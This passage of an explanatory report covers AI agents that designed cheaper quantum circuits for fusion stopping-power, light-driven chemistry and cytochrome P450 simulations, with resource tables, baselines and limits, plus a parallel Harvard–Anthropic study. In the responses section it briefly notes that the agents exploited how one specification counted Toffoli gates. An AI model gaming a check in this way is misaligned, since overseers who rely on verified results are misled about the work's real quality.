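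With three electrons at a point, the average would be 0 instead of −2, and the circuit would apply the wrong force. The agents had to prove in Lean that this can't happen in any permitted state. The specification allows the shortcut because it requires the right answer only for states that obey the exclusion principle, as all real electrons do. A stricter specification, like the one for photochemistry, would have ruled out the shortcut.

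Checking every electron against every nearby point takes many gates, so the circuit does this only within about 0.03 nanometres, where the forces are strongest. Beyond that distance, it adds up the weaker forces pair by pair, as usual. Each pair then contributes 0.74 units to λ, about one-thirtieth of the baseline figure.

### Keeping the total momentum

The second-largest saving concerns the forces between electrons and protons. The protons can be anywhere, but the new method needs each one to sit on a grid point. For each proton, the circuit shifts all the electrons together until the proton lines up with the grid, applies the force and shifts them back. In the momentum description, this shift only changes the phase by an amount that depends on the electrons' total momentum.

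Earlier versions of the agents' circuit added up all 218 momenta four times in each walk step, which used about a fifth of the step's T gates. The final version keeps the total from one step to the next. Forces between electrons leave the total unchanged, and the protons and the alpha particle change it only while the electrons are on the spatial grid. The circuit clears the stored total just before that stage and recomputes it just after, which takes only two sums per step.

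This cuts the T gates per step by 10%. It needs a register of 42 qubits, 14 for each of three directions, because the sum of 218 numbers between −31 and 31 can range from −6,758 to 6,758. The register adds about 1% to the qubit count, so the spacetime volume falls.

### The size of one run and the need for 500

The baseline's T count is more than three times the top of the range for an application-scale machine, while the new average is near the middle. The qubit count was already near the bottom of its range and is now slightly below it. A medium-term machine is still far too small, because the new circuit needs more than twice as many qubits as it would have and about 35 times as many T gates as it could perform.

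Gate counts also vary between runs. A run that simulates ten units of time needs about ten times as many gates as one that simulates a single unit. The longest runs of the new circuit take about 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates, nearly twice the average, and the machine must be able to complete these too. They still fit within the upper part of the application-scale range.

These figures are for a single run, and calculating one value of the stopping power takes 500 runs. For all 500, the new circuit needs about 5.3 × 10¹³ T gates and has a spacetime cost of 2.29 × 10¹⁷, compared with 2.71 × 10¹⁸ for the baseline. The improvement is still 11.8-fold because both circuits need the same number of runs. The runs are independent, so the machine has to keep its errors under control for only one run at a time, and several machines could share the work.

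The number 500 is an estimate. Rubin and colleagues calculated that each of the ten times would need between ten and a thousand samples, depending on the alpha particle's speed and the accuracy required, and used 50 in their resource estimate. Accepting an error five times larger would cut the number of samples roughly tenfold. They did not directly calculate how many extra samples the random thermal motion of the electrons would require, but they expect the 50 to cover it.

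### What a stopping-power value would contribute to fusion

Simulations of whole fusion pellets need stopping powers for so many conditions that they rely on fast, approximate models. Researchers calibrate these models against a small number of more detailed calculations, today usually done with TDDFT. A quantum computer could provide better reference values. Even a smaller simulation would help, and Rubin and colleagues suggest one with 29 quantum particles to measure TDDFT's accuracy.

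A single value, however, would apply to only one speed, density and temperature. The certified circuit works for any arrangement of the protons, but only for alpha particles with energies up to about 1.6 MeV, less than half their starting energy. The density it simulates is at the lower end of the 1 to 10 grams per cubic centimetre that Rubin and colleagues consider relevant on the way to ignition. Denser fuel can need a much larger simulation. Their example of a proton in deuterium at 10 grams per cubic centimetre has 1,729 electrons and would take 33,038 logical qubits with the older method, well beyond an application-scale machine.

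The result would still be approximate. Preparing the exact thermal state of the electrons is probably too hard even for a quantum computer, so the protocol starts from mean-field states, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. Speeds at or below the Bragg peak, where better values would be most useful, may require more precise measurements and possibly a different measurement method. The simulation also follows only one alpha particle, whereas *Observation of a high degree of stopping for laser-accelerated intense proton beams* describes collective effects in dense beams that could greatly change how far the particles travel. This matters for fast ignition, in which a separate particle beam heats the compressed fuel.

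Even a complete and accurate table of stopping powers would be one of many inputs to the design of a fusion pellet. Designers could use it to check whether their models predict too much or too little heating, but it would not by itself make a pellet ignite or lower the price of a power plant.

Some press coverage makes this easy to misunderstand. Labomaru wrote that Google had cut the computing cost "of inertial confinement fusion" by a factor of 11.8, which readers could take to mean cheaper fusion. Radar Digital more carefully described a saving in "a calculation associated with" this kind of fusion.

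## The chemistry simulation: a molecule reacting to light

The fusion simulation could keep its protons fixed because they would hardly move during a run. A chemical reaction rearranges nuclei, so the photochemistry simulation has to let them move. Its circuit stores the position of every nucleus and electron and applies the laws of quantum mechanics to both.

### Why light-driven reactions need moving nuclei

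Chemists usually treat electrons and nuclei separately, an approach called the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron, so the electrons adjust almost instantly when the nuclei move. A chemist can therefore hold the nuclei still, calculate the electrons' energy, move the nuclei a little and repeat. The results form a potential energy surface, a map of the energy for every arrangement of the nuclei, and its slopes give the forces on them. The approximation works well for most molecules in their lowest energy state.

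Light can move the electrons into a higher-energy state, which has its own surface. Where two surfaces come close together, a small movement of the nuclei can shift the electrons from one state to the other. The molecule can then be in a superposition of both states, with the nuclei moving differently in each, and no single surface describes it. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this from solar energy, light-driven catalysts, atmospheric chemistry and photolithography, which prints patterns on computer chips.

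Nuclei also show quantum behaviour. A hydrogen nucleus can tunnel through an energy barrier it lacks the energy to cross, which matters in reactions that transfer hydrogen. Chemists have many approximate methods for such cases, but Pocrnic and colleagues point out that these can mishandle important effects, such as how often a reaction leads to one product rather than another. Exact calculations on ordinary computers are feasible only for the smallest molecules.

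A full quantum simulation would let chemists calculate reaction rates and yields without knowing in advance which effects matter or which path the reaction takes. On a quantum computer, it may also take less computation than the usual approach of treating electrons and nuclei separately. *Quantum simulation of real-space dynamics* (2022) cites an earlier result showing this for reactions with more than four atoms.

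Vibronic simulation, another kind of quantum simulation, needs fewer resources because it includes only selected electronic states and describes the nuclei by their vibrations. Researchers must first choose which states and vibrations to include and fit the model to many conventional calculations. This is hard when nuclei travel far, as they often do in photochemistry. Published resource estimates for this approach may also be too low. *An Oracle-Free Quantum Algorithm for Nonadiabatic Quantum Molecular Dynamics* (2026) criticises one set, by Motlagh and colleagues, for using 16 grid points per vibration without checking that this was enough, and for leaving out terms that link different vibrations. The paper uses 1,024 points in its own recalculation.

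### The molecule and the older estimates

Pocrnic and colleagues, most of whom work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, estimated the resources needed to simulate five reactions. Google's researchers chose the largest. The molecule in that reaction, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons and resembles molecules that chemists have proposed for harvesting sunlight. After the molecule absorbs light, an electron and two protons move in a linked process.

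The simulation places the molecule in a cube 4.4 nanometres wide. Each particle's position takes three 8-bit numbers, so the 234 particles need 234 × 24 = 5,616 qubits. The circuit must reproduce one femtosecond of motion with an error of at most one hundredth.

Like the fusion circuits, the baseline consists of walk steps, and their number grows with λ, the sum of the weights in the Hamiltonian. The original estimate was about 1.36 × λ × t steps for a simulated time t. Pocrnic and Motlagh (2026) then proved in *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* that barely more than λ × t steps are enough. The steps approximate the molecule's evolution with a series, and the proof shows that the circuit needs fewer terms of it. Shirobokov and colleagues applied this result to the molecule, which lowered the baseline by more than a quarter.

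| | Original estimate | Updated baseline | Agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk steps | 12.1 million | 8.93 million | 3.33 million |
| T gates per step | about 90,000 | about 90,000 | about 30,200 |
| T gates | 1.09 × 10¹² | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,198 | 6,033 |
| Spacetime cost (Q·T) | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |

Without the update, the reported improvement would have been 11.2-fold instead of 8.22-fold. The new circuit also meets a stricter specification, which limits the error left in the scratch qubits as well. By that measure, the older circuit is only guaranteed to keep its error to about 0.04.

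The factor of 8.22 combines three times fewer T gates per step, 2.7 times fewer steps and 3% fewer qubits. The agents reduced the scratch qubits from 582 to 417, but 93% of the new circuit's qubits store the molecule. Pocrnic and colleagues suggest using fewer qubits to store it with the help of pseudopotentials, which replace each atom's inner electrons with a modified force from its nucleus. Leaving out the two innermost electrons of every carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atom would save 1,296 qubits. However, Eklund, Tikku and colleagues warn in *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) that nobody has validated pseudopotentials for simulating the motion of nuclei.

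### Three changes to each walk step

In each walk step, the circuit selects pairs of particles in superposition, weighted by their charges. It brings their coordinates to a subroutine that calculates the distance r between the particles and applies an energy proportional to 1/r. The agents found a method that needs fewer computing resources for each of these tasks.

| Part of the walk step | Baseline (T gates) | Agents' circuit (T gates) |
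|---|---|---|
| Bringing coordinates to the subroutine | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Weighting pairs by charge | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Calculating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |

**Copying coordinates.** The baseline's subroutine works on two fixed sets of qubits, so the circuit swaps the selected particles into these sets, applies the force and swaps them back. Because the selection is in superposition, every particle needs its own conditional swap in each direction. The agents' circuit instead copies the two particles' coordinates into scratch qubits. A circuit can copy the bits of a coordinate within each branch of a superposition, even though quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state as a whole.

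The electric energy depends only on where the particles are, so the original coordinates can stay in place. Afterwards the circuit erases the copy by measuring it in a way that reveals nothing about the coordinates, then corrects the phases. Making the copy takes 24,194 T gates, but erasing it takes only 908. One team proposed the idea at a conference, and another refined and proved it. The idea lowered the spacetime cost by 34%, the largest single reduction for this problem.

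**Calculating 1/r by sampling.** The coordinates are whole numbers, so both circuits can easily compute r² by subtracting and squaring. Computing 1/r from r² would normally take a square root and a division. The circuits avoid both operations by making 1/r an average over the branches of a superposition.

The baseline numbers its branches from 0 to M, where M is about a billion. Branches with a number m below M/r count as +1. The others alternate between +1 and −1 and cancel out, which leaves an average of 1/r. To tell the two groups apart, the circuit checks whether m²r² is less than M², and multiplying these large numbers takes many T gates.

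The agents' circuit divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each one by a cubic polynomial:

w₀(1 − x)³ + 3w₁x(1 − x)² + 3w₂x²(1 − x) + w₃x³

Here x runs from 0 to 1 across the interval, and the four coefficients w come from a table of 512 numbers. The terms multiplying w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the probabilities that, of three random numbers between 0 and 1, none, one, two or three are smaller than x. The circuit puts three scratch registers into equal superpositions, counts how many hold a value smaller than x and looks up the matching coefficient. In the middle of an interval, for example, w₀ and w₃ each have probability 1/8, and w₁ and w₂ each have probability 3/8. The average coefficient is the polynomial's value, which the circuit gets using only comparisons and a table lookup, without calculating the polynomial directly.

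**Splitting charges into units.** A carbon nucleus has six times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so each pair of particles that includes it needs six times the weight. The baseline prepares these unequal weights directly, which takes a quarter of its T gates. A nucleus of charge Z attracts an electron exactly as Z unit charges at the same point would, so the agents' circuit can start from an equal superposition, which is easy to prepare. It uses simple logic to assign six branches to each carbon nucleus, one to each hydrogen, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen, and each branch applies the force of a single unit charge. Earlier papers had proposed this method, and the agents' circuit uses it for every weight in the Hamiltonian.

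### A possible unit error in the baseline

These three changes reduce the computation in each step, but the smaller number of steps comes from a lower λ. In atomic units, λ is 216,000 for the baseline and 80,450 for the new circuit. Much of this difference may come from a mistake in the older estimate.

Pocrnic and colleagues give a formula for λ in terms of the width L of the cube and the grid spacing Δ, which is L/255. For this molecule it works out at about

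λ = 116,700 / (4Δ) + 9.07 × 10⁷ / L²

with lengths in bohr, the atomic unit of length (about 0.053 nanometres). Their list of parameters gives the width as 44 ångströms, or 4.4 nanometres, which is 83 bohr. With that width, the formula gives a λ of about 103,000. It gives the published 216,000 only if the width is 44 bohr. The published values for two of their smaller reactions, ammonia with boron trifluoride and ethene with oxygen, also fit only if the listed widths are in bohr. Other figures in the paper fit ångströms, such as the minimum distance between nuclei, so the error is probably in λ.

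Google's specification uses 44 ångströms. If the baseline used the same width throughout, its step count would fall by a factor of about 2.1, and the improvement would shrink from 8.22-fold to about 3.9-fold. The new circuit's proven resource requirements would not change.

### What one femtosecond buys

The new circuit's T-gate count is about the midpoint for an application-scale machine, and its qubit count is within that machine's range. But the circuit simulates only one femtosecond. Pocrnic and colleagues use a frequency of one vibration every eight femtoseconds for the hydrogen molecule, so its bond completes only an eighth of a vibration in that time. Other bonds vibrate more slowly because hydrogen is the lightest element.

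Even fast light-driven reactions usually take tens or hundreds of femtoseconds, and many take far longer. After one femtosecond, the protons in C₂₃H₂₀N₃O would still be close to where they started, so a simpler simulation with fixed nuclei might give almost the same answer. One femtosecond is useful mainly as a unit for comparing algorithms. Pocrnic and colleagues estimate the gates for a longer simulation by multiplying the one-femtosecond count by the number of femtoseconds.

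| Simulated time | Walk steps | T gates | Spacetime cost (Q·T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond (verified circuit) | 3.3 million | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8 femtoseconds (one hydrogen vibration) | 27 million | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 femtoseconds | 333 million | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The agents' algorithm can simulate about eight femtoseconds with the resources the baseline needs for one. An application-scale machine at the top of its range could simulate about three femtoseconds.

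The table's figures for longer simulations are slightly too low because errors add up. Running the verified circuit 100 times in a row would simulate 100 femtoseconds, but the guaranteed limit on the error would grow from 0.01 to 1, which is too large to be useful. Each run would therefore have to be more accurate, which takes few extra gates. In the original estimate, making the error a billion times smaller adds only about 50% more Toffoli gates. The number of qubits also grows very slowly with simulated time.

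A chemist would also need many runs to get a useful result, such as the quantum yield, which here means the probability that the molecule has turned into a particular product after a given time. Each run ends with a measurement that finds either that product or another. If the true yield is near 50%, it takes about 25 runs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and about 2,500 to get within one point. A technique called amplitude estimation would reduce the 2,500 runs to the equivalent of about 100, but the machine would have to perform those 100 as one unbroken computation.

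Eklund and colleagues, a group from two Australian universities and Google, estimated the resources for a complete calculation of this kind, including the starting state and the final measurements. They considered small molecules that sunlight breaks apart in the atmosphere. Calculating a yield to within 9.5 percentage points would take 3,000 to 8,000 logical qubits and between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ Toffoli gates. Converted to T gates, the gate count is 400 to 400,000 times the total for the agents' one-femtosecond circuit. The estimate does not include the agents' improvements, which might lower it. Eklund and colleagues call chemical dynamics a promising application of early quantum computers, but even their lowest gate count is more than 100 times what an application-scale machine could perform.

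### The demand for correctness on impossible states

The photochemistry specification, unlike the fusion one, requires the right answer even for states that real electrons cannot be in, such as all 187 at the same grid point. Shirobokov and colleagues mention this as a case where the choice of specification limits what agents can achieve.

The requirement adds walk steps because λ must be large enough to cover all 17,391 pairs of electrons repelling each other at full strength. With a looser specification, the circuit could use a smaller λ, as the fusion circuit does by relying on the Pauli exclusion principle.

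The same method could suit this molecule. Forces between pairs of particles make up most of λ here too, and the electrons are already on a spatial grid, so the circuit would not have to move them there first. But checking which electrons share a point would add T gates to every step. The nuclei are also harder to handle than the fixed protons in the fusion fuel, because each can be in a superposition of many positions. Shirobokov and colleagues do not estimate how much the method could save. If the specification were loosened, the older circuit would still meet it and could serve as the baseline, but part of any further improvement would then come from the easier requirement.

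## The enzyme simulation: how cytochrome P450 breaks down medicines

The enzyme circuit estimates the energy of electrons around fixed nuclei, whereas the fusion and photochemistry circuits simulate particles as they move. Its spacetime cost is about a thousand times smaller than that of either of the others. The agents' saving was also smallest on this circuit, at 2.49-fold.

### Why the energy states of one molecule matter

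Cytochrome P450 enzymes (P450s) are proteins that help the body get rid of foreign substances. Goings, White and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* that humans have 57 kinds, two of which metabolise more than 70% of all drugs. In the most common reaction, the enzyme inserts an oxygen atom between a carbon atom and a hydrogen atom of the drug. The resulting OH group lets the body process the molecule further.

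If a P450 breaks down a medicine too fast, the body clears it too early. Some reaction products are toxic, and two medicines can interfere with each other through the same enzyme. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (Caesura, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes P450s as "anti-targets", proteins that drug designers try to avoid. The researchers were from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim.

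The reaction depends on Compound I, a short-lived form of the enzyme that carries the oxygen atom. It has an iron atom in the middle of a flat ring, the heme, with the oxygen on one side and a sulfur atom from the protein on the other. In its lowest energy states, Compound I has three unpaired electrons, whose spins can point up or down. The molecule is in a quartet state if all three spins point the same way and a doublet state if one points the opposite way. The sextet state, with five unpaired electrons, has a much higher energy.

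Compound I's reactivity depends on its spin state, so chemists need to know which states have the lowest energies to predict how fast the enzyme attacks a drug. Approximate methods such as density functional theory give conflicting orders for these energies. The order also depends on small changes in the surrounding protein, which is why chemists call Compound I a "chameleon".

Small errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At body temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five. Chemists define "chemical accuracy" as an error of this size or smaller.

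### The model and its accuracy

Goings and colleagues built their model from X-ray structures of CYP3A4, the P450 that metabolises about half of all marketed drugs. They removed the solvent and all the protein except the parts attached to the iron. They chose an active space, a set of orbitals whose electrons the calculation treats in full detail. An orbital is a pattern in space that can hold up to two electrons with opposite spins. The largest active space, which Google's researchers used, has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. The circuit stores it in 116 qubits, one for each spin in each orbital. In a doublet state, the electrons can occupy the orbitals in about 6 × 10³² ways.

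The circuit finds an energy by phase estimation. Each walk step changes the phase of the quantum state by an amount that depends on the energy, and a 16-qubit register records the total. More steps give a more precise result:

number of walk steps ≈ π × λ / (2ε)

Here ε is the permitted error and λ measures the size of the Hamiltonian, as in the other two simulations. The specification sets ε at 1 millihartree (mHa), or 0.63 kcal/mol; a hartree is the atomic unit of energy. With a λ of 30.3 hartrees, the formula gives about 47,600 steps. The agents' circuit needs 47,487, because they proved a slightly tighter bound.

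The circuit has to cover energies up to 100 mHa above the lowest state. This range includes the sextet state, which is about 75 mHa above the quartet. But the doublet and quartet states differ by only about 0.1 mHa, a tenth of the permitted error, so the circuit could not determine which is lower.

Reducing the error to 0.1 mHa would take ten times as many steps and about 13 billion T gates, more than a medium-term machine could perform. Even that might not be enough, because the simplified energy formula in the specification matches a standard estimate of the energy only to within 0.28 mHa. Some of this error might cancel when chemists subtract one state's energy from another's.

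### How the baseline was built

Google's researchers started from *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025). Its method writes the Hamiltonian as a sum of squares plus a constant. Squares cannot be negative, so the constant is a floor below which no energy can lie. If the lowest energy is close to the floor, the phase changes more strongly with energy, and the circuit needs fewer steps. The λ in the formula is then

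λ = √(G × (2Λ − G))

where G is the distance from the floor to the top of the energy range and Λ is the overall size of the sum of squares. For the new circuit, G is 4.8 hartrees and Λ is 97.4, which gives the λ of 30.3.

The published estimate was 1,150 logical qubits and 1.96 billion T gates, a spacetime cost of 2.26 × 10¹². Shirobokov and colleagues made several changes to it before comparing. They extended it from the lowest state to the whole 100 mHa range, which added 0.85%. The published calculation had also taken the two energies that define G from slightly different Hamiltonians, and correcting this removed about 5% of the steps.

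The largest change was in how the circuit handles rotation angles. The published circuit loaded all 57 angles of a term at once, with 15 bits each. Following a suggestion by Caesura and colleagues, the Google researchers reduced this to 13 bits. They then used methods from Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, to load the angles in three batches of 19 and reuse idle qubits. This cut the total to 481 qubits but raised the number of T gates per step by about a fifth. The resulting baseline is 1.09 × 10¹², just under half the published figure.

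| Estimate for the 58-orbital model | Logical qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost (Q·T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goings and colleagues, 2022 | 1,434 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Caesura and colleagues, 2025 | 999 | 6.8 × 10⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, 2025 | 1,150 | 1.96 × 10⁹ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Google's updated baseline, 2026 | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
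| Agents' circuit, 2026 | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The agents' circuit has a spacetime cost 5.2 times lower than the published figure. The Google researchers reported a factor of 2.49 because people had already found the rest of the reduction or published the methods for it. The spacetime cost has fallen about a hundredfold since 2022, with human researchers accounting for a factor of about 41 and the agents for the last 2.49.

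Google's specification also fixed the factorisation, which is a compact way of writing the energy formula, so the agents could improve only the circuit. Many of the earlier gains had come from better factorisations. In the work by Caesura and colleagues, a better factorisation made the calculation 8.23 times faster, while changes to the circuit made it only 1.12 times faster.

### Giving each term its own qubit

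The energy formula contains hundreds of terms, each involving a particular mixture of the 58 orbitals. To apply a term, the circuit uses 57 rotations to turn the mixture into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and then reverses the rotations. Each mixture has its own list of 57 rotation angles.

The baseline stores the number of the chosen term in binary and uses it to look up the angles in a table. The lookups take many T gates, and each batch of angles fills 19 × 13 = 247 qubits, more than half of the baseline's total.

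The agents replaced the binary number with a one-hot register, in which each term has its own qubit and only the chosen term's qubit is 1. Suppose there are four terms, and a certain bit of an angle is 1 for the first, third and fourth. The circuit can find this bit by adding those three terms' qubits, which gives 1 if the chosen term is one of the three and 0 otherwise. CNOT gates can do the addition, so it takes no T gates. Building the register takes only 296 T gates, and the circuit does this twice per walk step.

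According to Shirobokov and colleagues, Caesura and colleagues had already found a plain one-hot register narrowly worse than a table lookup because it needs more qubits, and had suggested combining it with binary encoding. The agents' circuit does this. Each of 145 qubits stands for two orbital mixtures, and one further qubit indicates which of the two is meant. A plain one-hot register would need 290 qubits to cover the same 290 mixtures, more than the 247 that the angles took up in the baseline.

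The circuit uses a similar register when it prepares the weights of the terms. Together, the two registers account for 96% of the T gates saved in each step.

| Part of the walk step | Baseline (T gates) | Agents' circuit (T gates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Preparing the weights | 6,920 | 2,862 |
| Switching between spins | 928 | 464 |
| Decoding the term's number | 264 | 440 |
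| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

A smaller saving comes from how the circuit handles the two spins. The baseline's rotations act only on the spin-up qubits, so the circuit swaps the spin-down qubits into their place and back. Swapping two qubits only changes the sign of one joint state. The agents' circuit therefore counts how many of the 58 pairs are in that state and flips the sign if the number is odd. It can use one count for two rounds of swaps, which halves the T gates for this task.

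These savings might be smaller on some hardware. Caesura and colleagues studied a photonic design in which Clifford gates use most of the resources needed to load data, and the agents had no reason to reduce the number of those gates.

### The smallest saving on the most feasible simulation

The enzyme circuit needs far fewer resources than the other two simulations, but the agents' improvement does not change the class of machine it needs. The old and new circuits both fit on a medium-term machine, and so does the published estimate from 2025. The improvement matters most for a machine that can perform between 1.3 and 2.3 billion T gates, which could run the new circuit but not the baseline. The new circuit is still much too large for an early machine. It needs more than a thousand times as many operations as such a machine could perform, and over three times as many logical qubits as in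 Preskill's example.

However, the agents made their largest cut in qubits here, 31%, compared with 23% for fusion and 3% for photochemistry. There was more to cut because only 116 of the baseline's 481 qubits store the molecule. If qubits are scarcer than gates on the first suitable machines, as Shirobokov and colleagues expect, this reduction could be more useful than the figure of 2.49 suggests.

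The new circuit uses more qubits than a version described by Caesura and colleagues, which needs only 271. That version loads each angle just before using it and, by their own measure, requires about three times the computing volume of their standard one.

### Whether this calculation needs a quantum computer

Goings and colleagues designed the model to find out where quantum computers might outperform ordinary ones. On ordinary computers, their main method was the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which stores a quantum state as a chain of tables of numbers. Larger tables give a more accurate energy but take much longer to compute. Their largest DMRG calculation used 43 orbitals. They estimated that a calculation with 58 would take about 36,600 processor hours over a month and might still be too inaccurate. They concluded that a quantum computer could have an advantage here, but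 warned that a new method for ordinary computers can always overturn such a claim.

Two years later, Menczer, van Damme and colleagues (2024) ran the 58-orbital calculation on a single server with eight graphics processors, as described in *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method*. They found that the doublet and quartet states have the same energy to within about 0.1 mHa. Shirobokov and colleagues accept that classical calculations have now converged for this model. Chemists would therefore probably learn nothing new about P450 from running the agents' circuit on it, though it would be a good test of the quantum computer.

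Classical methods have since gone further. *Orbital optimization of large active spaces via AI-accelerators* (2025) describes calculations on other molecules, with 82 electrons in 82 orbitals, that took days. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues simulated the other standard enzyme benchmark for quantum computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of metal atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, and many researchers thought it was beyond classical methods.

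Zhai and colleagues found that the difficulty comes mostly from the number of competing states, each of which is fairly simple. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of quick calculations, then applied more accurate methods to the best ones. Their estimate of the lowest energy has an uncertainty of about 1 kcal/mol.

This uncertainty depends on extrapolation. The lowest energy that the DMRG calculation reached directly, which is a strict upper limit, is 8.76 kcal/mol above the final estimate. Several extrapolations and a second method support the result but do not prove it. A quantum computer with a good starting state could measure the energy without extrapolating, which is an advantage, but a narrower one than solving a problem that ordinary computers cannot solve.

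The case for quantum computers is stronger for larger models. Menczer and colleagues expect that determining the order of the doublet and quartet states will take more than 58 orbitals and a better treatment of the orbitals left out of the model. Shirobokov and colleagues argue that their circuit improvements will carry over to larger models. This is plausible, but the one-hot register needs more qubits as the number of terms grows, so the best mix of encodings may change.

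A medium-term machine may not be able to simulate the models that classical methods can't handle. Goings and colleagues estimate that going from 58 to 500 orbitals multiplies the number of gates by about 190. If the agents' circuit grew at the same rate, a machine limited to 3 billion T gates could handle about 80 orbitals, close to what classical methods have already managed for other molecules.

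Simulating the whole P450 model would take about 500 orbitals. With the 2022 method, this would need 9,000 logical qubits and 6 trillion T gates, 20 times as many gates as an application-scale machine could perform. Since then, the number of T gates for the 58-orbital model has fallen 24-fold. The same reduction at 500 orbitals would bring the calculation just within that machine's range, but nobody has shown that the savings hold for a model that large.

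A quantum computer would also need a classical computer to supply a good starting state. Phase estimation returns the lowest energy only if the starting state is close enough to the lowest-energy state. If the squared overlap between the two is one half, the machine needs two runs on average. *Quantum Loading of Charge and Spin-Adapted MPS* (2026) estimates the resources needed to load DMRG states of the 58-orbital P450 model onto a quantum computer. Google's figures leave out these resources. The paper's compressed states match the original DMRG states to better than 99.9%, but nobody has the exact states to compare them with. For small models, a classical calculation that gives a good starting state often gives nearly the right energy too. Quantum computers would be most useful for molecules where DMRG gives a reasonable starting state but not an accurate energy.

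### What one energy leaves undone in drug design

The model of Compound I contains no drug, so its energy cannot show how fast the enzyme would break down a particular one. Chemists would have to add the drug and calculate the energy barrier, which is the difference between the energy before the reaction and the highest energy during the reaction. If each of these energies has an error of 1 mHa, the barrier has an error of about 1.4 mHa, enough to change the predicted rate by a factor of four.

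The full reaction cycle also has at least eight intermediate stages, and a mistake in one can change the predicted chemistry. Not every stage needs a quantum computer. Goings and colleagues studied four forms of the enzyme and found that simpler classical methods could describe all except Compound I.

Even a correct barrier applies to only one arrangement of the atoms. In the body, the drug and the protein move constantly, and more than one drug molecule can fit into CYP3A4 at once. Caesura and colleagues point out that averaging over this motion usually takes about a million energy calculations, so each should take seconds or less. At a million T gates a second, the agents' circuit would take about 22 minutes to calculate one energy and about 40 years to calculate a million, so drug companies would more likely use a few quantum results to check or calibrate faster approximate methods.

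## Responses and parallel results from quantum computing researchers

Searches through 5 December, twelve days after Google's announcement, found no public comment on the result from a quantum computing researcher outside Google. But several other groups published work on AI-designed quantum circuits between mid-October and mid-November. Their papers are the best available evidence on whether savings like Google's are plausible.

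### Comments on Google's result

Twenty-two of the paper's 25 authors work at Google, and the other three were consultants on assignment there. Ryan Babbush of Google Quantum AI and Ben Jaderberg of Google DeepMind signed both the paper and the blog post. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind is the paper's last author. Their views are known mainly from these joint texts, and no separate statement by a Google executive was found.

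Shirobokov and colleagues write that their approach shortens the path to practical quantum computing. They also expect researchers to spend less time designing circuits and tracking resources by hand, and more time posing problems and interpreting the answers. Phoenix reports that Google hopes to shorten some design work that used to take people years.

The paper also claims that researchers need to review only the specification before a run and can then trust any verified solution. This seems too strong, because such a review did not prevent agents from exploiting how one specification counted Toffoli gates.

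The researchers whose estimates Google used as baselines, such as the Xanadu group behind the photochemistry estimate, are among the outsiders best placed to judge the result. No comment was found from them or from well-known specialists such as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, the quantum chemist Garnet Chan, the quantum algorithms researcher Nathan Wiebe or the physicist John Preskill. Checking the baselines by hand takes time, so the lack of comment is not evidence for or against the result.

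### The Harvard and Anthropic study

The most similar work came out on 15 October, more than three weeks before Google's paper. Gu and colleagues, from Harvard and Anthropic, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 written descriptions of eight circuit-design tasks. Claude wrote each circuit as a Python program. A separate program checked the circuit and scored it by multiplying its number of Toffoli gates by its peak number of qubits. Claude used the score and any error messages to try again. People wrote the instructions and occasionally asked for a broader search.

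Claude reduced both the qubits and the Toffoli gates in seven of the tasks. One task was to design a decoder for decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. The older circuit used a method whose sequence of operations depends on the data, which is awkward when the data are in superposition. Claude replaced it with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times. Antipov (2026) reports in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* that this and later changes cut the gates in the decoder's most resource-intensive part about twelvefold.

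The eighth task was to add two points on an elliptic curve, an operation that a quantum computer would repeat many times to break some widely used cryptography. The hardest part is finding a modular inverse. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. An ordinary computer can find the inverse with a method called divsteps, which takes hundreds of small steps and chooses between operations at each one. The computer can discard each choice immediately, but a quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it would normally store a record of every choice, which takes many qubits.

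Claude found a way to work out past choices from the numbers still in the circuit. Its first rules worked only on small examples, so it derived new algebraic relations, tested them numerically and wrote a proof in Lean. Reconstructing a choice takes gates, so the circuit reconstructs only the choices that need few gates and records the others.

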